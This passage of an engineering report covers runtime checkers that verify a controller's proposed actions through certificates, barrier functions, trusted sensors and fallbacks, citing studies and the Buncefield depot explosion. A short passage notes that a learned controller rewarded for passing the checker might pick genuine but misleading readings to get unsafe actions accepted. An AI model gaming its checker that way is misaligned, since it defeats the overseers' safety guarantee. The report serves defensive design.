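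Necula and Lee's theorem prover took 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof when it needed no human help. Checking the proof took 0.78 to 2.35 milliseconds, thousands of times less. The checker was about five pages of C code. The kernel checks each packet filter only once, whereas most machines need a check for every new action.

Researchers now propose similar certificates for software agents. In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, Gabbay (2026) suggests that an agent attach a short cryptographic proof that an action, such as approving an invoice, satisfies a formal policy. The policy itself may still be incomplete. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) tested proof-checked conditions on an agent that handled files. The conditions blocked 67% of the unsafe actions injected into the test, while a list of forbidden patterns blocked 28%. The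 conditions that needed extending could be identified from the log of misses.

### What the controller sends and what the checker computes

The three kinds of certificate divide the work differently between the design stage, the controller and the checker.

| | Evidence certificate | Plan certificate | Standing certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work done in advance | Decide which readings would support the claim and how far apart they may be | Build a model of the machine and set limits on its errors | Find a function or set and prove that it keeps the machine safe |
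| What the controller sends | The action, signed readings and the conclusion | The planned motion or settings, often with a way to stop | Only the action |
| What the checker computes | Whether each reading passes and the gaps are small enough | Where the machine could go, and whether that overlaps an obstacle | The function's value and rate of change at the current state |
| What drives the cost | The number of readings | The number of time steps and obstacles | At run time, the size of the function; in advance, mainly the number of state variables |

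State variables are the quantities that describe the machine's condition at one moment, such as the angle and speed of each joint in a robot arm.

### Evidence certificates: covering the gaps between readings

An evidence certificate must cover places where no sensor took a reading, so its designer needs a physical limit on how much the measured quantity can change between readings. Suppose a 100-metre pipe with a thermometer at every metre must stay at or below 80 °C everywhere, and its temperature changes by at most 3 °C per metre along its length. If neighbouring readings in the certificate are at most 2 metres apart and the outermost ones are within 1 metre of the ends, every point of the pipe is within 1 metre of a reading and at most 3 °C hotter than it. The checker can therefore accept the certificate if the readings meet these spacing limits and none exceeds 77 °C.

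Deciding which thermometers to trust is the hard part. The controller might use a learned model of faults and maintenance records to do this, and leave out any reading it classifies as false. If it wrongly leaves out a thermometer at a spot that has reached 81 °C, the thermometers on either side will read at least 78 °C, and the certificate fails. If it leaves out two neighbouring thermometers, the gap becomes 3 metres and the certificate also fails. The checker detects both mistakes without needing a model of thermometer faults.

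If the controller sends the readings in order, the checker needs one comparison per reading and one per gap. Halving the permitted gap doubles the number of readings needed along a pipe, quadruples it over a surface, and multiplies it by eight throughout a volume. The method fails where nothing limits the change between readings. For example, a set of thermometers cannot rule out a hairline crack, because a crack can fit into any gap between them.

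### Plan certificates: bounding where the machine can go

For a plan certificate, the checker uses reachability analysis to calculate a region that contains every position the machine could reach while it carries out the plan. It refuses the plan if that region overlaps an obstacle. The region may be larger than necessary, which causes some false refusals, but it must not leave out any position the machine could reach.

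Take a warehouse robot on a straight track that plans to drive at 1 m/s for half a second and then brake to a standstill. It knows its position to within 0.05 m and its speed to within 0.1 m/s, and it can brake at 2 m/s² or harder. From its estimated starting point, its centre can move forward by at most

0.05 + 1.1 × 0.5 + 1.1²/(2 × 2) ≈ 0.90 m.

If the front of the robot is 0.30 m ahead of its centre, the region ends 1.20 m ahead. The checker accepts the plan if the nearest shelf is 1.30 m away and refuses it if the shelf is 1.10 m away.

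In three dimensions, the checker can enclose the robot and each obstacle in boxes whose sides are parallel to the axes. Two boxes overlap only if their ranges overlap along every axis, so one test takes at most six comparisons. If the obstacles move, the checker divides the plan into short steps and compares the boxes for each step. With 20 steps and 50 obstacles, it makes 1,000 box tests, or at most 6,000 comparisons. A planner with only five options at each of the 20 steps has about 95 trillion possible plans to choose from. Good planners use complicated methods to avoid examining more than a few of these, and the checker doesn't need those methods.

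For a machine with more complicated motion, finding a tight region can require a search. The controller can also run that search and send the resulting boxes with the plan. The checker then confirms that the first box contains the current state, that every state in one box leads into the next, and that neither the boxes nor the movement between steps touches an obstacle.

### Standing certificates: barrier functions

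A standing certificate moves almost all of the work to the design stage. The most common form is the barrier function, written h. Suppose the machine's state x changes according to dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the control input and f and g come from the model. As Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) define it in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, a barrier function has to satisfy three conditions:

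- h(x) ≥ 0 in every state where the machine may start;
- h(x) < 0 in every unsafe state;
- wherever h(x) ≥ 0, the control input satisfies dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

Here α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0, such as a positive constant times h. The third condition allows h to fall while the machine is well inside the safe set, but the maximum rate of fall shrinks as h approaches zero. At h = 0, h can't fall any further, so the machine cannot cross into the unsafe states.

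Consider a trolley on a rail that ends 10 metres from the start, with a motor that sets the speed u directly. Let h = 10 − x, the distance left, and α(h) = 0.5h. Since dh/dt = −u, the condition becomes

u ≤ 0.5(10 − x).

The checker accepts any speed up to 3 m/s when the trolley is 4 metres along the rail. The limit falls to 1 m/s at 8 metres and zero at 10 metres. If the controller always drives at the limit, the trolley keeps approaching the end without reaching it. Starting 6 metres from the end, the trolley is 2.2 metres away after two seconds and 0.8 metres away after four. If the checker runs every 0.1 seconds and the trolley holds its speed between checks, the trolley covers at most 5% of the remaining distance before the next check.

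A heavy trolley can't change its speed instantly, so its controller sets the acceleration a. The function h = 10 − x no longer works, because its rate of change depends only on the current speed v, and the condition therefore doesn't include the proposed acceleration. The designer has to include speed in h, for example as h = 10 − x − v²/(2b), the distance that would remain after braking to a stop at b. The condition is then v(1 + a/b) ≤ 0.5h. With x = 4 m, v = 4 m/s and b = 2 m/s², h is 2 m, and the checker accepts only accelerations of −1.5 m/s² or below, so the trolley must already be braking. It can always comply, because even at h = 0 the condition requires no more than braking at b.

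In both cases the checker evaluates one inequality, regardless of how the controller chose the action. It is harder to find h and prove the third condition for every state in the safe set. An engineer can do this on paper for a trolley, but for many machines nobody knows a suitable formula for h.

### Training a network to be the barrier

Researchers therefore train neural networks to act as h, often together with the controller. In the learner–verifier method that Henzinger and colleagues describe, the learner adjusts both networks until they appear to satisfy the conditions on a sample of states. The verifier then searches for a state where a condition fails. If it finds one, it adds that state to the training data and the learner adjusts the networks again. The loop ends when the verifier proves that no such state exists, or when time runs out.

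One way to verify the network is to test it on a grid of states. A limit on how fast the tested quantities can change lets the verifier draw conclusions about the states between grid points. But the number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 20 points per variable, two variables need 400 points and six need 64 million. A robot arm with seven joints has 14 variables, one angle and one speed per joint, and would need about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ points.

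Other verifiers translate the network and the conditions into logical or numerical constraints for a solver. The networks are often built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive (active) and zero otherwise (inactive). For any fixed pattern of active and inactive units, such a network is a linear function. The patterns divide the states into regions, and if the machine's model is also linear, the verifier can check each region with a set of linear inequalities. But the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of units.

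Henzinger and colleagues show how quickly this becomes a problem, using the example of a satellite approaching another in orbit. The model has six state variables, three for relative position and three for relative velocity. They ran SEEV, a recent verifier for ReLU barrier functions, on networks of four sizes.

| Hidden layers | Units per layer | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | Proved safe | 50 seconds |
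| 4 | 8 | Proved safe | 253 seconds |
| 8 | 16 | No result | Over 2 hours |
| 16 | 16 | Found unsafe | 6 seconds |

The largest network took the least time because one counterexample is enough to reject a barrier function, whereas a proof has to cover every region. The table also shows that the number of state variables is only a rough guide to what a verifier can handle. On the same model, SEEV finished a proof in under a minute in one case and had no answer after two hours in another.

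Two papers from November 2025 present methods meant to raise this limit. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* applies a technique that encloses a network's output between two linear functions over a whole region of states. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* reports better performance than existing approaches, particularly for systems with many variables. But no known exact method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. For a machine with dozens of variables, a designer should first try to write a barrier by hand or split the machine into parts with separate barriers, rather than count on a verified neural barrier.

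### Verifying only the states ahead

A machine visits only a tiny part of its possible states, so most of a full proof covers situations that never arise. Henzinger and colleagues therefore replace the full proof, which is done in advance, with a smaller one at every control step. Their monitor uses the current state and the known limits on the control inputs to calculate a region that contains every state the machine could reach within a chosen time. This is the same reachability analysis as for a plan certificate, except that the monitor has no plan and must allow for every permitted input.

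If the region contains no unsafe state, the monitor does nothing more. Otherwise, it searches between the current state and the unsafe one for a point where h = 0. It checks the barrier conditions in the ReLU region around that point, then in the neighbouring regions, where exactly one unit has switched between active and inactive. It continues until it has covered the part of the boundary that the machine could reach. If a condition fails anywhere, the monitor triggers a fallback.

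The monitor must allow for the machine's movement during the calculation. Suppose it observes the state every ε seconds and must always give at least H seconds' warning. Each calculation must finish within ε seconds, and its result is then used for up to another ε seconds, until the next one is ready. Each calculation must therefore cover the 2ε + H seconds after it starts.

In the satellite study, ε was 0.1 seconds and the monitor looked up to 200 steps, or 20 seconds, ahead. Henzinger and colleagues ran it from 323 random starting states for each network. It raised no alarm with the two networks that SEEV had proved safe. With the network that SEEV could not prove safe, it found violations in 5 runs when it looked 40 steps ahead and in 164 when it looked 200. At 200 steps, the published counts for this network add up to only 306 of the 323 runs. The calculation took less than 16 milliseconds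 per step on average.

That is fast enough on average, but the guarantee requires every calculation to finish in time. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that more computation is needed when the machine is near the boundary of the safe set, which is when a late answer matters most. They do not report the worst-case time, which an engineer would need. They also tested only one linearised model of the motion. An alarm means that a barrier condition fails somewhere the satellite could go, not that the satellite was about to crash.

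The method also makes the checker bigger, because the monitor needs code for reachability, a search through the regions and a solver for linear inequalities, all of which become part of the trusted base. A checker with a proven barrier function only evaluates an inequality. A barrier function proved in advance also covers all future time, whereas the monitor covers only the next H seconds, so it needs a fallback that still works from the edge of the region it has checked. The monitor is most useful when a full proof is infeasible, and for finding bad barrier functions during testing.

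### Where checking becomes as hard as finding

Claims that something does not exist are often hard to certify. One multiplication proves that 8,051 has factors other than 1 and itself. No multiplication can prove that 8,053 has none, and the short certificates that do exist for primes depend on deeper mathematics. Similarly, one clear path proves that a robot can leave a room, but proving that nobody is in the room requires evidence from every corner.

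The road distances and the barrier function both avoid this problem. Each replaces a claim about all possible routes with an inequality that a program can test one road or one state at a time. There is no general method for finding such functions, and complexity theory gives a reason to doubt that there could be one. McConnell and colleagues prove that if both the "yes" and the "no" answers to a type of question have short certificates that are quick to check, the question belongs to a class called NP ∩ coNP. Most computer scientists believe that this class excludes the NP-complete problems, which include many kinds of planning and scheduling. McConnell and colleagues add that certificates have still worked for the best solutions to some NP-complete problems, so the theory does not rule out success in particular cases. A designer can often avoid the difficulty by requiring a certificate only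 that the proposed route is safe, rather than that it is the safest possible.

Long time horizons weaken plan certificates because small uncertainties accumulate. If wind or a slope can change a vehicle's acceleration by up to 0.2 m/s² either way, its position can be off by up to 0.1 m after one second, 2.5 m after five and 10 m after ten. Checking a ten-second plan still takes little computation, but the vehicle could end up anywhere in a region 20 m wide, so the checker would reject almost every plan. The controller therefore has to submit short plans and replace them often.

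Contact makes certification harder because forces change abruptly when surfaces touch. If a metal part has a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre, a one-millimetre position error can mean a force of 100 newtons instead of none. Each contact point can also be separated, sticking or sliding, so a robot hand with ten points has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible combinations. A checker that cannot determine which one applies has to allow for all of them. Certifying that an arm won't hit anything on its way to a box is therefore far easier than certifying that its fingers won't crush what is inside. For the fingers, a simple limit on motor force may be the better condition to check, although it protects fewer objects.

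When many machines interact, the amount of computation depends on whether the checker can consider them a few at a time. A robot moving on a floor has four state variables, two for position and two for velocity, so ten robots have 40, which is far too many to verify a single barrier function for the whole group on a grid. But ten robots form only 45 pairs, and if each pair has its own separation rule, the checker can test all the rules quickly. As with RSS on the road, designers have to choose the rules so that obeying one never forces a robot to break another. Where the robots' tasks make that impossible, as when several of them carry one heavy object, the checker has to consider the whole group at once.

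### Measuring the gap in a new domain

Before committing to a certificate, a designer can write a prototype checker and compare its code size, running time and proof effort with the controller's. The prototype must include every library and solver that the real checker would call.

The LEDA programs were about 7 and 11 times as long as their checkers, and the LiDAR checker needed only 32 lines. A ratio of three, as with the lane-line certificate, may mean the checker repeats part of the controller's work. Line counts are misleading when the checker contains a neural network, because the code that runs the network is short but the network's behaviour depends on thousands or millions of trained weights. A neural barrier function should count as small only if someone has verified it.

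The designer should time the slowest check on the machine's own processor. That check has to finish within the control interval and leave the fallback enough time to act. If it doesn't, the designer can have the controller do more of the work, such as sorting the readings or sending the boxes, or move work to the design stage by using a standing certificate. If checking an action still takes about as long as choosing one, the certificate has no useful advantage in running time.

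Proof effort is harder to estimate in advance. Jackson and colleagues cite figures showing that the proof of the seL4 kernel took one person-year for every 330 to 400 lines of code. At that rate, a 300-line checker would take less than one person-year and a 5,000-line checker more than twelve. Operating-system kernels are unusually intricate, so these estimates are good only to an order of magnitude. Work on graph algorithms is a more direct precedent. In *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification*, Rizkallah describes how she and her colleagues formally verified checkers from LEDA. By the time of the 2019 talk *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms*, Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow had moved on to verifying complex algorithms directly. Engineers who can verify a controller directly may not need a certificate, but they can't do this for a learned controller whose correct behaviour nobody can specify.

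The proof must also show that a passing certificate implies safety. A designer can test this early by asking a colleague to explain why it does. If the explanation relies on the controller, for instance on the network usually being right when it reports high confidence, the certificate has the same flaw as the log of calculations, and the controller is still part of the trusted base.

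## Giving the checker evidence it can trust

Even a checker with a correct proof can accept a dangerous action, because it tests sensor readings, not the machine's actual state. At the Buncefield oil depot in England, petrol began flowing into a storage tank on the evening of 10 December 2005, at 550 cubic metres an hour. According to Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (2006), the reading on the tank's level gauge stopped changing at about 3 a.m., although filling continued at the same rate. The tank should have been full by 5.20 a.m., but pumping continued and the depot exploded. Such a checker, testing the overflow condition h + qT/A ≤ H, would have allowed the filling throughout, because the stuck gauge supplied h.

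### How much interpretation each source needs

Some readings indicate a hazard almost directly, while others need a lot of processing first. If the checker relies on the processed result, the processing becomes part of the trusted base. The table lists readings from those that need the least processing to those that need the most.

| Source | What it measures | What else has to hold |
|---|---|---|
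| Limit switch | Whether a moving part is pressing a contact | The switch is in the right place and has not stuck |
| Pressure gauge | How far the pressure bends a diaphragm | The calibration is correct and nothing blocks the inlet |
| Track circuit | Whether a current flows through a section of rail | A train's wheels touch the rails well enough to short-circuit them |
| Satellite navigation | When signals from several satellites arrive | The signals came by a direct path, and the orbit and clock data are correct |
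| LiDAR ranges | How long laser pulses take to return | Solid objects reflect the pulses, and the pulses cover the whole area |
| Camera image | Brightness and colour at each pixel | Software can tell which patterns of pixels matter |
| Learned state estimate | Nothing directly, since a network calculates it from other readings | The network works in the present conditions |

A sensor's ranking depends on the claim being checked as well as the device. A single LiDAR range measurement takes less processing than a satellite position, but it isn't enough to establish that a road is clear. A camera fixed in front of a lamp and used only to check whether it is lit would rank much higher in the table.

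Simple sensors also fail. Buncefield had an independent high-level switch that should have stopped the filling automatically. The safety website Human Factors 101 explains that the switch needed a padlock to hold it in its working position, and the supplier had not made the padlock's importance clear to the people who installed and maintained the switch. But engineers can list the ways a simple sensor fails and test for each of them. Sometimes they can make the likely failures harmless. If a wire in a track circuit breaks, the current stops and the track appears occupied, so trains stop. Rust or leaves on the rails are more dangerous because they can insulate the wheels and hide a train.

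There are four main ways to keep interpretation out of the trusted base, and a domain can combine them.

### Readings signed by the sensor

A signature from the sensor shows the checker that the controller has not altered a reading. Besides the fast hash with a shared secret, Jackson and colleagues timed three public-key methods of signing, which don't require the sensor and the checker to share a secret. Signing and verifying 100 LiDAR points took 18 milliseconds with the fastest of these and more than half a second with each of the other two.

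The signature should also cover the time of the reading, as it did in the group's camera tests, where the checker accepted images up to 0.8 seconds old. A car travelling at 30 m/s covers 24 metres in that time, so the designer has to add that distance to the stopping distance.

Many industrial sensors cannot sign their readings. A gauge that sends its value as an electric current would need either new electronics or its own wire to the checker. The separate wire gives the same protection as signing, as long as nobody can tamper with it.

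A signature proves where a reading came from but not that it is true. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark of simulated attacks on LiDAR, describes an attacker at the roadside who fires synchronised laser pulses to add or remove points. Standard cybersecurity defences have difficulty detecting this because the interference happens in the physical measurement, and the sensor would sign the false points. If the attacker only removes points, a certificate with a density check will fail and the car will stop. But if the attacker replaces the reflections from a real obstacle with false ones from beyond the stopping distance, the certificate will pass. Accidental faults such as a loose mounting can also corrupt all of a sensor's signed readings at once.

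### A separate sensor for the checker

The checker can also have its own sensor. Jackson and colleagues suggest a version in which the certificate contains only coordinates, and the checker takes the readings at those points itself. The controller still has the difficult task of choosing the points.

More often, the extra sensor is a cheap device that measures one critical quantity, like the switch at Buncefield. It has to be tested regularly, because a switch that operates only in emergencies can be broken for months before anyone notices. If hidden failures occur λ times a year and engineers test the switch every τ years, it is out of action about λτ/2 of the time. For a switch that fails once in 50 years, that is 1% with annual tests and 5% with a test every five years.

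Two independent sensors that are each out of action 1% of the time will both be out only 0.01% of the time. If 5% of failures disable both at once, the figure rises to about 0.06%, and most of it comes from these common-cause failures. A shared power supply, a hard frost or a technician repeating a mistake could cause them. Using different types of sensor helps, but not against poor maintenance. The Buncefield gauge had stuck intermittently since August 2005, according to Human Factors 101, and neither the site's managers nor its maintenance contractors dealt with the problem effectively. Staff there also failed to notice that the switch was not working.

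A checker's sensor may also need a simple algorithm, like the geometric obstacle detector that Bansal and colleagues used. They tested it on recordings of 16 clear-weather scenes, in which 7,565 labelled obstacles posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison matched 7,402 of these to the detector's output. They inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the detector had missed none. They attributed 153 of the mismatches to inaccurate labels and 10 to the detector splitting a vehicle into pieces. The result is encouraging, but the final count depends on their own judgement and the test included no bad weather.

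The guarantee assumes that every solid object within range returns a laser pulse. Smoke, dust, fog and rain can break that assumption, as can very reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces. As a rule of thumb, Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts LiDAR range by a factor of 10 and dense fog by a factor of 100. Their simulated car has a maximum safe speed of 17.7 m/s in clear weather, when its range is 100 metres. Their formula lowers this to about 12.1 m/s at a range of 10 metres and 3.6 m/s at 1 metre. The checker needs a trustworthy measurement of visibility to apply the right limit, but Bansal and colleagues leave that to other work.

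### Tests for agreement between measurements

A checker can use simple arithmetic to test whether measurements of the same process agree. If liquid flows into a tank at a measured rate q for a time Δt, and nothing flows out, the level should rise by Δh, where A·Δh = q·Δt and A is the tank's cross-section. At Buncefield, the gauge stuck while 550 cubic metres arrived every hour. A checker that received both measurements and allowed a discrepancy of 50 cubic metres would have detected the mismatch in under six minutes, more than two hours before the tank should have been full.

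*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to robots and vehicles that find their position with LiDAR. It compares that position with one calculated from inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation and do not depend on laser light. The paper reports that this accurately detects LiDAR spoofing, including a new attack it introduces. But inertial errors accumulate. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² puts the position off by 0.5 metres after 10 seconds and 18 metres after a minute, so the comparison is strict only over short periods, and a false position that drifts slowly may go undetected.

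When two measurements disagree, comparing them doesn't show which one is wrong. The checker can use the more dangerous value, but it will then refuse more actions that are safe. Alternatively, the designer can add a third sensor and have the checker use the middle value, but that value will be wrong if two sensors share a fault.

Sensors sometimes disagree even when nobody is tampering with them, which can make an attack hard to recognize. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes using mirrors to make LiDAR detect an object that the camera does not. Because this looks like an ordinary mismatch, software that combines the sensors' data has difficulty dismissing the false object.

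### Maps and equipment that report their own state

In some places, the surroundings can supply the evidence. A surveyed map gives the position of a wall, so the checker doesn't need to recognise one in an image. A contact sensor can show whether a door is closed, and a crane can transmit the position of its arm. The checker then reads the value and checks its signature.

A map shows only what was there during the survey, and it is useful only if the machine's position is known, so the positioning system becomes part of the trusted base. Equipment has to report what it has actually done. If a valve transmits "closed" because it received the command to close, the signal won't reveal a failure to close. A contact on the moving part can reveal it. The message also has to identify the right valve or door.

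The site's owner pays for installation, inspection and updates. One wrong survey can give every machine on the site bad data, and one radio failure can stop them all if the checkers treat a lost signal as a sign of danger, as they should.

### When the controller chooses the evidence

None of these methods stops a controller from selecting genuine but misleading readings. Suppose a vessel must stay below 10 bar and the true pressure is 10.2 bar. The gauge's random errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 bar, so a single reading falls below 10 bar about 16% of the time. If the controller can choose from 20 independent readings, it will find at least one below 10 bar about 97% of the time. That reading is correctly signed and recent, but it doesn't show that the vessel is safe.

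This could also happen without a malicious controller, for example if a filter discards "outliers" or if training rewards the controller for passing the checker.

A certificate therefore has to prove that no readings were left out, as well as prove the readings themselves. The LiDAR density check does this by rejecting spatial gaps. For readings taken over time, the sensor can number each one, and the checker can require an unbroken series. If the checker requires all of the last 20 pressure readings and tests their average, the chance of a false pass drops to about 4 in a million, provided the errors are independent.

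The controller must also have no influence over the limits used to test the evidence. In the LiDAR certificate, the controller supplies these limits, and Jackson and colleagues' published code uses whatever values it receives. A faulty controller could pass with very few points by sending a short stopping distance and wide spacings. A production checker would have to set the limits itself or calculate them from trusted readings. The lane certificate has a similar weakness because the controller can supply the thresholds that determine which parts of the image count as markings. In its tests with openpilot, however, the group used fixed thresholds.

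*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that a checker may use unverified content from the controller only if the guarantee holds whatever that content is. A controller can safely suggest a few actions from a set that the checker has already found safe, because this can only narrow the choice. The checker breaks the rule if it skips a test whenever the controller reports high confidence.

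### A limit that applies to every checker

Wan and colleagues also prove a limit on what any checker can achieve with a given set of observations. Take two situations and one action that is safe in the first but unsafe in the second. A train might be approaching a junction that is either clear or blocked, for example, and the action is to continue at full speed. Three quantities matter:

- δ, the total-variation distance between the observations in the two situations, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that any event has in one and in the other. It is 0 if the observations have identical distributions and 1 if they never overlap.
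- ᾱ, the risk of false acceptance in the unsafe situation.
- β, the loss of usefulness, meaning the probability that the checker refuses the action in the safe situation.

The result is

ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1.

The proof starts from the unsafe situation, where the checker accepts the action with probability at most ᾱ. Its decision depends only on the observations and perhaps its own random choices, so the probability of acceptance in the safe situation is at most δ higher, which makes it at most ᾱ + δ. The checker therefore refuses the safe action with probability at least 1 − ᾱ − δ.

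With δ = 0.9 and ᾱ = 0.001, β is at least 0.099, so the checker has to refuse the safe action about one time in ten, even though the evidence is fairly good. At δ = 0.9, an ideal observer would identify the right situation 95% of the time if the two were equally likely.

With many sensors, the checker has to refuse even more safe actions. *Observation Design for Certified Control Authority* (Wan, Du and colleagues, 2026), a companion preprint, derives the exact trade-off for measurements with normally distributed errors. For such measurements, two values with δ = 0.9 are 3.29 standard deviations apart, and keeping ᾱ at 0.001 means refusing 42% of safe actions. Averaging two independent readings would cut this to about 6%. Averaging doesn't help when the sensor can't register the difference. For example, a thermometer can't distinguish a full tank from an empty one at the same temperature,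 however often the checker reads it.

The bound appears in a draft preprint, marked version 0.5, which also covers what happens when a controller keeps retrying. The proof is simple enough to check by hand and does not need normally distributed errors or a linear model. It assumes that the situation stays fixed during the decision, that the measurement method is fixed when δ is calculated, and that the same action is safe in one situation and unsafe in the other. The risk ᾱ is conditional on being in the unsafe situation. If that situation is very rare, a checker with a high ᾱ may still cause few accidents, but the designer would need good data on how rare it is.

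A certificate can help by giving the checker more signed readings, which may increase δ. The controller's unsupported opinion does not strengthen the guarantee, because a faulty controller could give the same opinion in both situations.

Designers may also be able to avoid distinguishing the two situations, either by proving in advance that the unsafe one cannot arise or by having the checker accept only actions that are safe in both, such as approaching the junction slowly enough to stop. Otherwise the fallback has to take over.

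### Ruling out every unsafe state

Real machines have far more than two possible states, which makes the checker's task harder. For example, a ring may have to keep a minimum gap from the shaft inside it. Sensors that measure only how the gap varies around the ring can tell a centred ring from one particular off-centre ring, but they cannot show that the gap is large enough, because a narrower gap with the same variation would produce the same readings.

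The companion preprint illustrates this problem with a constructed example, not data from a real machine. The sensing plan needed the equivalent of about eight measurements to distinguish two specified states. But no number of measurements under that plan could certify a restart of the machine, because the plan used only slope sensors, which do not register the average gap. Moving 0.23% of the measurements to a full scan made certification possible with 127 measurements. The example suggests that a designer should look for missing types of measurement before adding more of the same.

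Earlier work by another group supports the general point. In *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022) calculate how much task-relevant information a robot's sensor provides and derive an upper limit on the performance of any controller that uses that sensor. One of their examples is obstacle avoidance with a noisy depth sensor.

### How instrumenting a site can change the answer

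A domain meets the evidence condition only if sensors simple enough to trust can distinguish the values of the variables that determine safety. A designer can test this by listing pairs of situations that look alike but require different decisions, and checking which trusted reading would differ. If only a neural network can tell them apart, the domain currently fails the condition.

A mobile robot in a hospital corridor may be unable to tell whether a glass door ahead is open or closed. Laser pulses may pass straight through the glass, and a closed door may look much like an open one in a camera image. Suppose the best available image software is right 95% of the time for open doors and 95% of the time for closed ones, and the checker has no other evidence. If δ is then 0.9, the bound applies as before, and the trusted base also includes the image software.

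Now the hospital fits the door with a contact sensor that sends the robot a signed "fully open" message. If the sensor is wrong once in 10,000 times, both when the door is fully open and when it is not, δ is at least 0.9998. The checker can follow the message and keep both ᾱ and β at 0.0001, with no image software in the trusted base. It still needs evidence that nobody is standing in the doorway, because the sensor detects only whether the door is fully open.

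The hospital has to fit and test a contact on every such door along the robot's routes, which is feasible because it owns the building. On public roads, a carmaker can ask for equivalent changes but cannot make them itself. Jackson and colleagues suggest that autonomous cars might require higher standards of road marking, and Bansal and colleagues' guarantee needs a rule on the minimum height of obstacles.

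## Making refusal safe

When a checker refuses an action, the machine still needs a command, and a trusted fallback has to supply it. A warehouse robot's fallback can just brake, but an aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, so its fallback has to be able to fly it.

### Where a refusal leaves the machine

Machines fall into three groups according to what happens if they stop.

| Result of stopping | Examples | What the fallback has to do |
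|---|---|---|
| Safe | A warehouse robot, a train on open track | Bring the machine to rest and hold it there |
| Safe for a limited time | An insulin pump, a reactor that needs cooling | Stop, then hand over to a person or a second system before the time runs out |
| Unsafe | An aeroplane, a walking robot in mid-stride, a ventilator | Keep controlling the machine |

A machine that cannot stop often uses a repeating motion as its fallback. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the examples of an aeroplane flying in circles and a spacecraft in a safe orbit. For a spacecraft approaching another one, *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) uses elliptical paths around the target as parking orbits. In the paper's model, the spacecraft can stay on such a path forever without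 using fuel. The circling aeroplane uses fuel, so its fallback also needs a way to land.

If a refusal is safe only for a limited time, that time has to be long enough for the handover. Suppose a reactor at 60 °C warms by 0.5 °C a minute once its cooling stops, and must stay below 80 °C. It would reach 80 °C in 40 minutes, so a refusal that stops the cooling is acceptable only if staff can reliably restore it sooner. The checker also has to count the total time across refusals. If it pauses an insulin pump for ten minutes at a time and restarts the count after each pause, the patient could go without insulin all day.

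The group also depends on where the machine is. A train can stop on open track, but it shouldn't stop in a tunnel full of smoke. The fallback there may have to be driving out, so the checker should let the train enter the tunnel only if it will be able to do that.

### The fallback must still work afterwards

The tunnel is one case of a general rule: the checker should accept an action only if the fallback will still work after the machine has carried it out. It isn't enough for the action itself to be harmless. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car traveling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall, that has not hit anything yet but can no longer brake in time.

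Take a robot driving at 3 m/s towards a wall. Its brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond and then slow it by 2 m/s². To stop, it needs

3 × 0.2 + 3²/(2 × 2) = 0.6 + 2.25 = 2.85 m.

At 3.0 metres from the wall, the robot can still stop with 0.15 metres to spare. The controller proposes continuing at the same speed for another 0.1 seconds. That would take the robot to 2.7 metres, where it could no longer stop in time, so the checker refuses and the robot brakes. The checker can accept this proposal only when the robot is at least 3.15 metres from the wall.

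The safety guarantee builds up one step at a time. The machine has to start in a state from which the fallback works. Each accepted action leads to another such state, and each refusal starts a fallback that works from the current state. This reasoning doesn't depend on how the controller chooses its actions, so Wan and colleagues conclude that a poor controller causes more refusals but does not weaken the guarantee, provided it can reach the motors only through the checker.

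A weak fallback also reduces performance. If the robot could always brake at 3 m/s² or more, it would need only 2.1 metres to stop and could drive closer to the wall at full speed. If a wet floor reduces the guaranteed braking to 1 m/s², it needs 5.1 metres. The designer has to assume the weakest braking the robot may get, not the average. A checker can also have several fallbacks and accept an action if at least one of them will still work.

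### Finding a way back by simulation

For the robot, one formula gives the stopping distance. For a more complicated machine, it may be very hard to describe every state from which the fallback works. The backup-set method avoids this by describing a small set of safe states in advance and simulating the fallback at run time to see whether it reaches them. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, use this formula:

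h_I(x) = min{ h_b(φ_b(T, x)), min over θ in [0, T] of h(φ_b(θ, x)) }.

The symbols are:

- x, the machine's state at the start of the simulation;
- φ_b(θ, x), the state it would reach by starting at x and following the fallback for θ seconds;
- T, the length of the simulation in seconds;
- h, a function that is non-negative when the machine is within its safety limits;
- h_b, a function that is non-negative in the backup set, a smaller set within those limits that the machine never leaves while the fallback is in control.

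Because h_I(x) is a minimum, h_I(x) ≥ 0 means that h is non-negative throughout the T seconds and h_b is non-negative at the end. The machine therefore stays within its limits on the way to the backup set and reaches it by the end, and the fallback can keep it there indefinitely. This means a simulation of a few seconds gives a guarantee with no time limit. To apply the one-step rule, the checker predicts the state after the proposed action and accepts the action if h_I is non-negative there.

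For the robot, h is the distance to the wall, and the backup set is the states in which the robot is stationary and has not hit the wall. The robot takes 1.7 seconds to stop, so T can be 2 seconds. If it starts 3.0 metres from the wall, h never falls below 0.15 metres and the robot ends at rest, so h_I is non-negative. If it starts at 2.7 metres, the simulated braking path goes 0.15 metres past the wall, so h_I is negative.

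An accident may still be avoidable when the value is negative. The machine might be able to swerve, or it might reach the backup set just after T seconds. Refusals in such cases are false, and the designer can reduce their number with a longer simulation or a larger backup set. According to Hobbs and colleagues, a large set may be impractical to calculate for a complex machine, while a long simulation is more sensitive to noise and errors in the model.

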